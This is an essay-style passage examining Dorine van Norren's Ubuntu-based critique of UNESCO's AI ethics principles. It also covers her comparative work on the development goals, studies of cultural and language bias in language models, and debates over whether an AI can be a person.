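# Dorine van Norren on Ubuntu and UNESCO's ethics of artificial intelligence

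## From diplomacy to Ubuntu, Buen Vivir and Gross National Happiness

Dorine van Norren is a Dutch diplomat and legal scholar who argues that global rules on artificial intelligence (AI), which their drafters present as universal, rest largely on Western ideas of the person, rights and the economy. In her main text on AI, a journal article published online in December 2022, she examines a 2019 study by an advisory commission of UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) organisation for education, science and culture. She does so from the perspective of Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy in which one becomes a person through other persons ("I am because we are"). She had already developed this approach in her work on the UN's development goals, which she compared for about a decade with Ubuntu and two other traditions: Buen Vivir, an indigenous Latin American idea of living well in harmony with nature,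 and Gross National Happiness, Bhutan's Buddhist-inspired approach to policy.

She studied law in Amsterdam and, as an exchange student in 1994, in Cape Town. In *African Ubuntu and its View on Law, Human Rights and Sustainable Development* (2025), she recalls asking what Ubuntu meant on a later visit to the township of Guguletu. The people present formed a circle and explained it to her one by one. She was then posted as a diplomat to Sri Lanka, where she first learned about Buddhism, and to Turkey. The African Studies Centre Leiden's profile page, *Dorine van Norren*, dates these postings to 1998–2001 and 2001–2005. From 2009 she worked for the Advisory Council on International Affairs, an independent body that advises the Dutch government. She drafted its 2011 report on the Millennium Development Goals, the eight goals for poorer countries that preceded the present ones, and wanted it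 to include Ubuntu and other non-Western views of development. Someone objected that this would amount to cultural relativism about human rights, treating them as valid only within particular cultures. Her text was left out, and the chairperson suggested that she research the question herself.

From 2016 to 2020 she coordinated UNESCO affairs at the Dutch education ministry, covering world heritage, education, and science and human rights, according to Worldconnectors' *Dorine van Norren*. She therefore knew UNESCO from a member state's side before she wrote about its AI ethics. Since 1 June 2026 she has held a special chair in intercultural rights, citizenship and sustainability at Leiden, one day a week for five years. The Dutch foreign ministry, where she has worked for thirty years, founded and funds the chair, according to Leiden University's *Dorine van Norren appointed Professor by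 Special Appointment at LUC The Hague*. She therefore criticises Western policy frameworks while employed and funded by a Western ministry.

### Three accounts of living well

Van Norren's account of Ubuntu relies heavily on the South African philosopher Mogobe Ramose, who sat on her doctoral committee and whom she calls her Ubuntu mentor. Ramose splits the word into *ubu-*, being as a whole that is still folded up, and *-ntu*, its unfolding. In *'Development' Perspectives from the Global South*, Boogaard and van Norren take this to mean that Ubuntu starts from motion and wholeness, while other philosophies start from rest and separate parts. Van Norren and Maren Seehawer, of the Norwegian School of Theology, Religion and Society, later described Ntu more concretely in *The Future of Sustainable Development Goals and Culture* (2025), as the life force in people, animals, plants and mountains,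 and equally in the dead and the unborn. On this account, the "we" in "I am because we are" includes everything that exists.

On this view, people have to learn to be human. They gain moral personhood, a standing in the eyes of the community, over a lifetime of caring for others and fulfilling a role among them. Boogaard and van Norren use two Sotho sayings to present the economic ethic that follows from this. According to one, a person who must choose between preserving a life and accumulating wealth should choose the life. In the other, the children of one family share even the head of a locust. Speculation in food or housing therefore goes against the common interest. The ethic also covers nature, because the living owe the dead thanks for leaving the land healthy and owe healthy land to those who come after them.

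Buen Vivir is the Spanish name for what Quechua speakers in the Andes call Sumak Kawsay. It puts the community of life before the individual and treats people as equal to animals, plants and mountains. Some indigenous languages have words for forest and trees but none for nature as something outside oneself. Ecuador's constitution accordingly grants rights to nature and allows any citizen to act as its legal representative. Adherents think in cycles because everything in nature grows and decays. They distrust the word "sustainable" about as much as "growth", since both suggest a linear process. In the economy, they seek reciprocity, redistribution and a way to stop relying on oil and mining. The meaning of Buen Vivir is disputed, however. Van Norren and Seehawer distinguish the state's version, which is close to socialism, from an environmentalist version among intellectuals and an indigenous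 one that stays close to Sumak Kawsay. They also note that oil extraction and mining grew in Ecuador after 2008, under governments that had included Buen Vivir in their national plans.

In Gross National Happiness, happiness means inner balance. This state of mind lets a person live in harmony with others, and from there with nature, which Buddhists hold sacred because all things arise in dependence on one another. The economic side began as a protest against judging a country by its gross national product. *Sustainable Development Goals and Gross National Happiness*, an article in Bhutan's *Druk Journal*, reports that the country's constitution obliges the state to work for the conditions in which people can pursue Gross National Happiness, and that a national index tracks nine domains, including health, living standards, time use and community vitality. The index's scoring has an ethical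 idea built into it. Karma Ura, who directs the centre behind the index, explains in his foreword to van Norren's *Asian Gross National Happiness and its View on Law, Human Rights* (2025) that each person's result on each indicator is classed as sufficient or not, so income above the threshold adds nothing to the score.

Ubuntu, Buen Vivir and Gross National Happiness all put relationships above accumulation, but they have different starting points. Ubuntu starts with other people and extends to nature through ancestors and descendants. Some African philosophers therefore call it human-centred, though Boogaard and van Norren write that rural people tend to read it as biocentric, valuing all life for its own sake. Buen Vivir is fully biocentric. Van Norren describes Gross National Happiness as working outward from the individual's state of mind, although Ura puts the community first and sees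 it as forming the individual. Many adherents of Buen Vivir also reject the word "development" as a remnant of colonialism, while van Norren and Seehawer report that the Bhutanese take a pragmatic view of the UN goals and accept them as a good starting point.

### The seat at the table

Van Norren brought the three together in her doctoral dissertation, *Development as Service* (2017). She asked whether the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which UN member states adopted in 2015 for the period to 2030, take enough account of non-Western values. Her cases were South Africa, Ecuador and Bhutan. For each, she studied the philosophy, the laws and court rulings that draw on it, national policy, and what the country's diplomats did with it in the SDG negotiations. She also interviewed people in all three countries, a few Africans outside South Africa, and people involved with the goals, some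 at UN organisations. She keeps the interviewees anonymous, citing each by a letter for the group (A for Africa, B for Bhutan, E for Ecuador, S for the SDGs) and a number.

Van Norren finds several gaps in the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). The goal on peace and justice leaves out restorative justice, which South Africa practised through its Truth and Reconciliation Commission after apartheid. Ecuador's constitution gives nature rights, whereas the SDGs refer to the sustainable use of natural resources. Culture has no goal of its own and appears briefly in two sub-targets. She also objects that the scheme of targets and indicators comes from Western results-based management and presupposes that to know something is to measure it. Her title responds to *Development as Freedom*, in which the economist Amartya Sen defines development as the widening of what people are able to do and be.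 She finds this definition insufficient because it lacks reciprocity, interconnection and mutual aid.

Van Norren (2020), in *The Sustainable Development Goals viewed through Gross National Happiness*, asks whether giving the Global South (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America) a seat at the table is enough to make development inclusive. She grants that the SDGs contain language from all three worldviews, and says this can be seen as partial success or partial failure. But she finds that the goals still rest on linear growth and individualism, and give private companies no responsibility. Taking the other traditions seriously might mean replacing the word "development" with "inter-relationship", and fixed goals with an open-ended process.

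The argument depends on a distinction between joining a discussion and setting its terms. Boogaard and van Norren give a small, clear example from Mozambique, where a livestock project invited many parties to a shared platform. The research organisation, the charity and the donor had defined "development" before the project began, and the definition stayed closed to debate until the end. Whether the SDG negotiations worked like that is harder to establish. The record that van Norren and Seehawer summarise is mixed:

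- Ecuador campaigned for Mother Earth and harmony with nature as an overarching goal. It got an allusion to Mother Earth in the preamble and a mention of harmony with nature in target 12.8.
- Bhutan first promoted happiness as the overarching goal. After a change of government it stepped back and lobbied mostly for mental health in the health goal.
- South Africa did not specifically promote Ubuntu, and neither did the group of African states. The African group cared more about industrialisation, innovation and economic growth of 7 per cent.

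Ecuador's experience fits her thesis well and Bhutan's fits it partly, but South Africa's does not. Nobody kept Ubuntu out of the negotiations; the delegates who could have introduced it asked for growth, which she regards as the Western core of the goals. She replies that the equality, inclusion and partnership that developing countries pressed for align with Ubuntu. They may, but they also align with many other philosophies. Macharia Kamau, Kenya's UN ambassador during the negotiations, also views the outcome on culture more favourably than she does. In his foreword to van Norren's book *Development as Service* (2025), he recalls that he strongly supported including culture, that negotiators treated it as a theme running through all the goals, and that UNESCO counted this as a breakthrough.

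### Reading the goals to the Achuar

Van Norren told Leiden University about a conversation in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where she read the list of goals aloud to members of the Achuar, an indigenous people. At "no poverty" they answered that they did not see themselves as poor. At "zero hunger" they said that the forest gave them enough food. The goal of good health made them think of Western companies that came to steal their medical knowledge. The goal of clean water made them really angry, and they asked whether she meant to privatise their water and sell it back to them. She protested that these were not her goals and she was only researching them, but the conversation was over.

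The Achuar raised two different objections in these answers. On poverty and hunger, they rejected the premise that they lacked something. On health and water, they did not dispute the aim, but they distrusted whoever would arrive to carry it out, and their experience with outsiders gave them grounds. The SDG on water itself calls for access for everyone and does not mention privatisation. Better wording might therefore meet the first objection but not the second, which concerns power and trust. One conversation with some members of one community, retold briefly years later, cannot show how the Achuar as a people regard the SDGs, let alone how Ecuadorians do, but it does show how a goal that diplomats consider beyond dispute can sound to people who had no part in drafting it.

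### The method in 2025

The article with Seehawer adds a European tradition, Arbediehtu, the traditional knowledge of the Sami in northern Scandinavia, Finland and Russia. It describes the comparison with a term used by elders of the Mi'kmaw nation in North America, "Two-Eyed Seeing", which means looking with the strengths of indigenous knowledge through one eye and those of Western knowledge through the other. Van Norren and Seehawer extend this to many eyes, of which the Western is one. They propose an eighteenth SDG, on culture, with principles and suggested measures such as community vitality and restorative justice practices. They acknowledge the tension between this proposal and the complaint that goals and indicators are a Western device, and offer the culture goal as one way of reconciling the views, less controversial than rewriting goals that every member state has already accepted.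 The article mentions AI once, in passing, among the technological changes that complicate the task, and the proposed goal asks for a digital transformation that is ethical and culturally sensitive.

In the same year, van Norren turned the dissertation into four books, one on each philosophy and one that compares them. The Ubuntu volume has chapters on legislation, court rulings, public policy, diplomacy and the SDG negotiations, and none on AI. One chapter discusses criticisms of Ubuntu, including that it romanticises the past, that human rights already cover it, and that it negates women's rights.

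### Who speaks for a culture

When van Norren's first publication on Ubuntu came out, she was asked why she took it on herself to communicate what Africans should communicate themselves. She gives two answers in the 2025 preface. The first is that scholars of Africa, whom she had expected to support her, had relegated Ubuntu to the land of fairy tales and anthropologists. The second is that its truths were perhaps so obvious to those who lived by them that they long saw no need to spell them out. These answers explain why somebody should write about Ubuntu in policy debates, but they don't settle whether her version is right.

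She also acknowledges that describing these worldviews in the terms of Western scholarship distorts them, because such scholarship assumes an observer who stands outside reality. Her remedy is critical realism, by which she means working across disciplines, treating reality as layered and socially constructed, watching for power hidden in accepted knowledge, and giving weight to oral tradition and proverbs. She then tries to present each worldview as neutrally as possible before contrasting it with conventional theory. These habits are sensible, but she still has to choose which proverbs and philosophers to use.

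The interviews have the same limit. In Bhutan, the centre that compiles the happiness index hosted van Norren, and local journalists shared their telephone contacts. In Ecuador, the minister for Buen Vivir received her, and the economist Alberto Acosta introduced her to the government's critics. This was a good way to hear articulate people on several sides, but it cannot show how many Bhutanese or Ecuadorians share their views. The 2025 article has no interviews on Sami views of the individual SDGs, and no analysis of them exists, so van Norren and Seehawer assume that these views come close to Buen Vivir.

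Van Norren's texts differ on whether a culture has a single philosophy. Boogaard and van Norren accept that African thought also contains individualism and Western thought also contains communalism, and that the two differ in emphasis. Van Norren and Seehawer respond more boldly to the objection that modern Africans, Asians and indigenous peoples no longer form homogeneous groups. They argue that the majority often still holds to traditional worldviews and that even the elites have not wholly given them up. They offer no survey figures for this, and the one large survey they discuss, Bhutan's own, shows a decline in community vitality and spirituality.

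The sharpest challenge came from a participant at a 2023 development studies conference in Lisbon, who asked why the Global North had first colonised them and now wanted to decolonise them and tell them what to think. Van Norren and Seehawer report the question and respond by pointing to what countries have done with these ideas, including the failures. This record is van Norren's best evidence. South African judges have used Ubuntu in rulings on housing and family law, and Ecuadorian judges have enforced the rights of nature against their own government. These rulings cannot prove that a whole population shares a philosophy, but they show public institutions acting on it, and they do not depend on whom she chose to interview.

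## The critique of universal AI principles, 2020 to 2022

In 2020 van Norren applied the same method to AI. She examined a study by UNESCO's advisers, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST). UNESCO had requested the study in August 2018, and a COMEST working group finished it early in 2019. It argued for global rules but did not yet draft them. UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019) reports that COMEST recommended a standard-setting instrument, a text that member states adopt as a shared norm, and that the study would go to UNESCO's Executive Board in April 2019 to open the discussion with governments. COMEST also listed twelve generic principles for AI, from human rights to sustainability. Member states agreed to create such an instrument later in 2019 and adopted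 it in November 2021 as the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence.

Other bodies were already working on AI ethics, including the European Union, the Council of Europe and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. COMEST thought UNESCO could cover what they neglected, such as culture, education, science and communication. Peter-Paul Verbeek, the Dutch philosopher of technology who chaired the drafting, explained the study in April 2019 at a session transcribed by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. He called AI a "technology of the mind" because it affects how people think, understand the world and make choices. If AI does this, it is reasonable to ask whose ways of thinking go into it, and van Norren asked the same question about the study.

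### From working paper to journal article

Van Norren's critique began as a draft for Africa Knows, an online conference that the African Studies Centre Leiden held from December 2020 to February 2021. The conference page for van Norren and Verbeek, *The ethics of AI and Ubuntu*, and the University of Twente's record of Van Norren and Verbeek (2021) both list Verbeek as co-author, but the paper itself, van Norren (2020), *The ethics of artificial intelligence through the lens of Ubuntu*, names only her. A Dutch margin comment in the draft, beside a passage on what intelligence is, asks for Verbeek's input. The two evidently planned some collaboration, so she was not a stranger to the people she criticised. It is unknown how much of the critique he shares.

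The revised version, *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, appeared online in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* in December 2022. UNESCO had adopted its Recommendation by then, and van Norren had put the sentence calling the consultation of paramount importance into the past tense. Her abstract also adds ideas that are not in the working paper, including stronger privacy protection for groups and "intercultural deep learning algorithms", which would learn ethics from examples across cultures.

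In the abstract, van Norren describes her method as a literature overview applied to the UNESCO debates. She calls the article explorative because so little had been written on AI and Ubuntu. She ran no experiments and examined no AI system, and her predictions about what AI will do to African thought are hypotheses for others to test.

### Whose principles?

Van Norren sets out her reasoning most fully in the working paper, where she starts with who writes AI ethics guidelines. She reproduces a map from a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin and two colleagues at ETH Zurich, which shows that most issuers were in Europe and North America. The G20, whose only African member state at the time was South Africa, took its June 2019 AI principles from the OECD's. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) also describes a bias in global analyses of AI towards perspectives from the United States and a few other places.

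But a map of publishers only shows who wrote the documents, and their values could still be widely shared. The list of eleven values that van Norren quotes from the same survey supports her argument better. It ranks the values by how many documents mention them, with transparency at the top and solidarity, probably the closest to Ubuntu, at the bottom. She is less careful when she writes that COMEST's principles closely follow the "earlier" OECD guidelines, because COMEST's study is dated 26 February 2019 and the OECD adopted its recommendation that May. The drafters may have seen each other's drafts or drawn on the same ideas.

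Van Norren next claims that these texts start from an individual who holds rights. COMEST puts human rights at the head of its list, and its principle of autonomy requires humans to keep control of AI. She objects that the list omits the autonomy of a group, such as its power to decide what AI is for. This objection is fair to COMEST's list but weaker against human rights law. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN adopted in 1948, gives everyone duties to the community, "in which alone" a personality can develop fully. The two UN covenants of 1966, which made most of the Declaration's rights binding on the states that ratified them, both open with the right of peoples to self-determination.

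She concludes from this that human rights do not automatically cover African ethics. She writes that Africans would rather speak of human relations than of human rights. These relations extend to ancestors and descendants, and people have a duty to restore harmony after a breach. For example, if a data centre exhausts a region's groundwater, it may wrong people who are not yet born, and their case is hard to bring under a complaints procedure for living individuals. But van Norren supports the general claim about African rights and duties mostly by citing her own earlier work, so a reader of the working paper has to take much of it on trust.

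She also doubts that consultation will fill the gap, because African AI experts are not the same as African philosophers or sages, and many of them had a Western or Westernised education. The conference abstract asked whether African philosophers took part or "simply AI experts from Africa", and the working paper adds that these experts are "Western-trained". At least one African philosopher, the South African professor Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, was among the 24 independent experts UNESCO appointed to draft the Recommendation. In Rathenau Instituut's *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, she says that putting values at the centre let the drafters include perspectives that a dominant Northern vision would have left out.

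A philosopher from Africa need not work in African philosophy, as van Norren could answer, but Western education is a poor test of who may speak for a tradition. Her own account of Ubuntu and AI relies on two dissertations from South African universities and on articles in English-language journals. The working paper comes closest to consulting a sage in an endnote that cites a recorded message by the Zulu healer Credo Mutwa.

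Finally, she argues that the debate on bias does not go far enough. COMEST discusses an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men for technical jobs. Engineers could make such a tool treat women and men alike without changing its standard for a good employee. Van Norren calls this deeper problem epistemic injustice. The term refers to wrongly giving people or traditions less credit as sources of knowledge, and she applies it to the systematic undervaluing of non-Western knowledge systems. She fears that AI will make this undervaluing look objective. Distinguishing epistemic injustice from bias is useful because a system can treat all applicants equally by a standard that only some of them helped set. However, she gives no example of an AI system that discounts African knowledge, and the passage is among the shortest in the paper.

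### The argument from language

Van Norren's argument about language draws partly on COMEST. The commission had noted that AI often requires translating natural language into a formal language, one with fixed symbols and rules that a computer can process, and that this loses some meaning. Van Norren adds that the loss grows with a language's distance from English. She describes English as noun-based and aimed at results, and African languages as verb-based and aimed at processes. She thinks the essence of Ubuntu lies in the grammar of the Nguni languages, the southern African group that includes isiZulu and isiXhosa. Hardly anyone will program AI in a Nguni language, so she expects AI to leave out this worldview.

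The linguistic contrast is oversimplified. Nguni languages sort their nouns into classes that govern the form of the words around them, and *ubuntu* is itself a noun, with the class prefix *ubu-*. A milder version holds up better. According to *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), many African languages have a specific word for people's interdependence and the conduct it calls for, such as *botho* or *obuntu-bulamu*. This makes the idea readily available to their speakers, though others can learn it too, as van Norren's readers do in English.

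A programmer uses a programming language to tell a computer which calculations to make and in what order. An instruction to multiply two tables of numbers contains no view of personhood, and would give the same result if its keywords were in isiZulu. COMEST's warning fits systems for which people write the definitions by hand. For example, the designer of a welfare database has to decide who counts as family, and the computer then applies that decision to everyone. Developers instead train today's language models on enormous amounts of text, cut into fragments, and adjust each model's internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment well. The text includes proverbs and metaphors, but only those that somebody wrote down. Further training, in which people or other models rate the answers, then shapes what the model will say.

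Van Norren's worry therefore applies with more force to the training data. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, examined FineWeb2, a collection of non-English web text that developers use for training. African languages make up less than 0.5 per cent of its more than four billion documents, while Russian alone makes up 13.3 per cent. They also compiled scores on seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have overtaken, averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 in the African languages. The gap was small for recognising what a user wants (87.8 against 84.4) and large for mathematics (82.4 against 59.9).

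The more recent *AfriSUD* (2026) includes a test in which models label each word's part of speech in nine African languages, including isiXhosa, a Nguni language. Without examples, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.9 in isiXhosa, its lowest result, against an average of 80.2. With five examples, it scored 81.0, against an average of 86.7. The model could do much of the task after seeing examples, which suggests that limited data explains its low initial score better than a deep mismatch between isiXhosa and computers does.

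These scores all measure skill, but van Norren's claim is about values. If a language captures a people's worldview, a model should answer more like those people when questioned in their language. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, to four models and compared the answers with those of human respondents. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, changing only the language of the question moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137, depending on the model. Only one model came closer to the speakers of the language, by 0.012, and the other three ended up further away, by up to 0.034. Asking the model to predict how a person from a named country would answer worked better, bringing answers up to 0.075 closer. The models could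 therefore predict other people's values to some extent, but changing the language of the question did little to make their answers reflect those values. However, the study included no sub-Saharan language and tested Kenya in English.

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a larger body of human data, in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how acceptable 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in 10 situations. Four models estimated each society's average ratings, and the differences they estimated between societies were less than half the measured size. Using local languages improved the estimates modestly in a smaller test of 16 societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a difficult case for van Norren, however, because they share a language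 but differ in their norms. People in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire and gave different ratings, and no model reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

The same experiment partly supports her broader fear of a single default. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own picture of the United States, and for the fourth it came second. That picture was not especially accurate, however, since Americans' actual ratings ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness.

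Advice to individuals shows a similar tilt. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and duty to parents, framed for users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers, and for Nigeria the gap was 1.85 points. This is the closest match to what van Norren predicted, but it is rough because Nigeria's dilemmas were in English only, each dilemma was compared with a single survey question, and the two scoring models agreed only moderately. The advice was also 0.68 points more individualist than German survey answers, so "Western" may not be quite the right name for the tilt.

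Developers can at least change the language coverage. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) trained two open models in Uganda and report in *Sunflower* that the models are the best available at understanding most of the country's languages. They built both on Qwen 3, a Chinese model, so the better coverage still depends on foreign technology.

### Rights as a bedrock

Dorothy Gordon, a Ghanaian development economist who chaired UNESCO's Information for All Programme, was mainly concerned about that dependence. World Science Forum's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a rapporteur's summary of her remarks at a November 2019 session on AI ethics and Africa. She said that Africa's priority was to avoid new dependencies, and that technology was moving so fast that there might be no time to include everyone in the discussion. No global norms existed, but she thought the Universal Declaration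 of Human Rights should be the foundation of any future document on AI ethics. Van Norren quotes this passage and criticizes the last part because it assumes that human rights already cover African ethics.

Gordon's position is stronger than van Norren allows. If time is short, it helps to use a text that governments already recognise, and a government or company that finds it inconvenient cannot easily dismiss it as one critic's philosophy. The African Centre of Excellence for Information Ethics, which held a meeting on the COMEST study in Pretoria in August 2019, also treated human rights and the SDGs as a consistent way to orient AI. At Gordon's own session, Bunmi Banjo of Nigeria worried about the shortage of African researchers, data and broadband, while Stephanie Okeyo, who founded a science website, worried about education, jobs and data protection. The request for African cultural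 values in the framework came from Lucilla Spini of the International Science Council. As in the SDG negotiations, most African participants did not make a different philosophy their first demand.

A Western origin does not make a principle less valid. If it did, Ubuntu's African origin would count against using it to inform global rules, as van Norren proposes. Origin matters for other reasons. Most Africans had no say in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because colonial powers still ruled most of Africa in 1948, and drafters can overlook concerns that none of them share. Van Norren also suggests, plausibly but without evidence, that states may comply more readily with rules that incorporate several worldviews. These are reasons to reopen the drafting, but they do not weaken the case for a right against torture or discrimination.

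Most of van Norren's text suggests that she does not reject human rights. She writes in the working paper that Ubuntu "does not seek to replace Western philosophy", and in the abstract of the journal article that she aims at "enhancing the human rights debate". Some of her phrases do sound like a rejection, above all the warning that AI may veil the colonisation of minds in "one universal human rights paradigm". But she also draws on Article 27 of the Declaration, which gives everyone a share in the benefits of science. She finds this in line with Ubuntu's requirement that AI serve the whole society, although a collectivist view requires more than access for each individual. Frank-Siegel (2022), in a summary of *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Ubuntu*, likewise found agreement on Article 27 and friction over what a person is.

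Van Norren wants to widen human rights and objects to using them as the only vocabulary. She does not explain what should happen when the wider vocabulary conflicts with the older one. In the working paper, she applies the idea of openness towards the group to medicine. A patient who wants to keep a diagnosis from relatives would need to know whether the right to privacy or the relationship comes first.

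## The Ubuntu principles she proposes for AI

In the working paper, Van Norren presents her alternative as a table that lists an Ubuntu principle beside each of COMEST's twelve. Most of her entries are a few words long, and she comments on them in about a page.

| COMEST principle | What COMEST asks for | Ubuntu counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Follow international human rights standards | Human relations, including past and future generations |
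| Inclusiveness | Avoid bias and a new digital divide | "I am because we are" |
| Flourishing | Improve the quality of life | Wellbeing of the community, and human-ness |
| Autonomy | Keep humans in control at all times | Autonomy of the group and the individual |
| Explainability | Give insight into how AI works | Explainability towards the group |
| Transparency | Open up the training data | Transparency towards the group |
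| Awareness and literacy | Teach citizens the basics of algorithms | Education for moral personhood, to the group's benefit |
| Responsibility | Have developers and companies consider ethics | Duties towards society and AI |
| Accountability | Make it possible to hold someone to account | Accountability towards society |
| Democracy | Follow democratic principles | Participatory democracy and consensus-building |
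| Good governance | Have governments report on AI in policing, intelligence and security | Restorative justice and nation-building |
| Sustainability | Weigh benefits against the environmental impact of the whole production cycle | Harmony with nature and with past and future generations |

She changes explainability, transparency and accountability only slightly, mostly by adding to whom they are owed. She finds inclusiveness close to moral personhood but also calls it a Western term, since in Ubuntu nobody is outside the community to begin with.

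The change to autonomy has larger consequences. If a district clinic uses AI to decide which patients see the doctor first, COMEST's principle is met as long as a nurse can overrule the system. Van Norren's version would also give the people of the district a say in whether the clinic uses the system and for what purpose. One reason, given in *The Ubuntu Way*, an article on AI in health research, is that respect for autonomy in Africa has often meant respecting people because they belong to a community. Van Norren reads COMEST's "human control" as control by individuals, which seems a misreading. The phrase contrasts humans with machines, and a village council can control a system just as a nurse can. Her entry also names both the group and the individual without ranking them.

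The democracy row covers how the district should decide. Van Norren writes that the West emphasises representative democracy, while Africa gives priority to participation and consensus. With consensus, the residents would keep talking until they could all live with the decision, and a majority could not impose the system on a minority. But this takes time, and people may give in to pressure and call it agreement. Two of her own sources also point to difficulties with consensus. She quotes the anthropologist Mary Douglas and her co-author Steven Ney, who expect "systemic disagreement over fundamental principles" wherever a society admits cultural diversity into public life. She also cites an article by the philosopher M. O. Eze subtitled "Against Consensus as a Regulative Ideal", though for a different point. Consensus is a plausible way to run a clinic whose patients know one another, but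 it is much harder to see how a company would use it for a model with users in every country, and van Norren doesn't explain how.

In the good governance row, van Norren's proposal leaves out the regular reports that COMEST asks governments to make on AI in policing, intelligence and security. These are useful because a journalist can check whether a report has appeared. Van Norren considers good governance a largely Western term, and recalls that the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, at first objected to the development goal on the rule of law. Her proposal usefully adds restorative justice. If face recognition led the police to arrest the wrong man, they would have to face him and his family and repair the harm, as well as correct the database. But she also includes nation-building, which a government could use to justify intrusive surveillance. It would be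 better to add restorative justice and keep the reports.

On sustainability, COMEST accepts damage if the benefits are large enough. A duty to ancestors and descendants is harder to set aside for such benefits. Mensah and van Wynsberghe (2025), as summarised in Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), similarly regard environmental harm as a break in a spiritual order that includes ancestors, deities and future generations. On this view, companies that put digital waste sites in African countries because regulation there is weak are breaching solidarity, not just failing to comply with rules. According to the summary, Mensah and van Wynsberghe give little detail on how governance would change. Van Norren's table has the same weakness, since nobody could use it to decide whether to open a particular cobalt mine.

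### Sharing the benefits

COMEST's principle of responsibility covers how companies and developers build AI. Van Norren objects that it leaves out who benefits and where the profits go. In the abstract of *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, she calls her position "anticapitalist" and asks for equitable distribution and non-exploitation. The working paper gives more of the reasoning, much of which comes from a 2018 dissertation by Mitchell-Ron Black at the University of Pretoria. AI can raise productivity and take over tasks, but if society stays organised around accumulating wealth, the owners of AI gain power while people at the bottom lose work. She also quotes the theologian D. A. Forster, who holds that no technology should exploit people or the wider creation for individual gain.

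A company that records isiXhosa speakers and sells a translation service built on their speech could satisfy COMEST by considering the ethics of the product. Van Norren would also want to know what the speakers receive, but her answer to how much they should receive varies. She writes that under Ubuntu property has to be equally distributed, yet the practical example in her conclusion is an analysis of how AI benefits each stratum of society, which a company could carry out without sharing anything. She does not choose between taxes, public ownership, free access and payment for data. Afrika Techno Policy mentions one mechanism that other writers have derived from Ubuntu, a data commons, in which people govern data together as a shared resource. This would strengthen the speakers' bargaining position but would not change who controls the chips and the models.

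### Can a machine be a person?

Van Norren's entry for responsibility reads "duties towards society and AI". Including duties towards AI is odd, because she denies that a machine can be a person. She may only mean duties in the use of AI.

She begins her denial with transhumanism. The word usually refers to the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind, but she uses it for the belief that machines can replace humans. She sees this belief as René Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" taken to its extreme, with intelligence cut off from the body. In her account of Ubuntu, intelligence also resides in the pelvic area, as intuition, and in the heart, as sympathy with others, and one person's intelligence cannot be separated from other people's. A machine does not live through other machines or sympathise with anyone. She concludes in the working paper that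 Ubuntu would "definitely" reject the idea that machines can replace humans, but writes in the journal abstract that it "largely" rejects transhumanism.

Not all African philosophers reject transhumanism. In *Personhood in a transhumanist context* (2018), Ademola Fayemi finds that African conceptions of personhood already contain some transhumanist elements but lack others. He defends an "Afrofuturistic" account that accepts some transhumanist ideas. In *Transhumanism in Africa* (2021), Chimakonam argues against that account.

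Wareham (2021) makes the more direct challenge in *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, which distinguishes two meanings of "person". In the first, a person is anyone with full moral status, including rights. In the second, which is more common in African thought, personhood is an excellence that people achieve to different degrees. President Kaunda of Zambia used the second meaning when he said that Margaret Thatcher was "truly a person", confusing his guests, who did not realise he was praising her character. Wareham knows of nobody who has proposed that people must be excellent before they have rights.

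For full moral status he uses a theory by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who builds on the African emphasis on harmonious relationships. A being must be capable of taking part in such relationships in two ways:

- As a subject, it can think of itself and others as "we", work towards shared ends and care how the others fare.
- As an object, it is something that typical human beings can include in their "we", sympathise with, and help or harm.

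On this theory, most animals are only objects, and rocks are neither subjects nor objects. Wareham argues that an AI could be both. People already treat robots as companions and feel for the machines in films, so they could probably accept an AI as an object. It is harder to tell whether an AI could be a subject, because it might merely imitate care. Wareham replies that wrongly denying moral status is worse than wrongly granting it, as the history of slavery shows. He adds that a machine could not keep up the imitation, since a device that passed for human by looking up stored replies would need more entries than the universe has particles. This last argument is weak because language models now converse fluently without storing every reply, so a machine can talk fluently without either an impossible lookup table or real feeling. Wareham does not claim that any existing or future machine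 qualifies, nor that Metz's theory is the only African one.

Van Norren answers that Wareham leaves out the metaphysical side of Ubuntu. She argues that AI lacks Ntu, the life force, and that a person also needs feeling, intuition, a soul and the capacity to grow morally. Part of this answer does not address Wareham's argument, because moral growth belongs to personhood as something achieved. A newborn has not achieved personhood in this sense either, but still has a claim to protection.

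Her appeal to Ntu answers his argument, but it conflicts with her own description of Ntu as underlying all things, including mountains. She does not explain why the metals in a mountain should lose it once they are in a computer. More capable machines would not settle the matter, because Ntu is not a skill and no test can show whether something has it. This also means she gives readers who do not already believe in Ntu no reason to accept her conclusion. Feeling and moral growth are more open to evidence, although good behaviour alone might not prove either.

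She has a better reply to the claim that granting machines status too freely is the safer mistake. That mistake also harms people if they give machines the attention they owe one another.

### Care in one household

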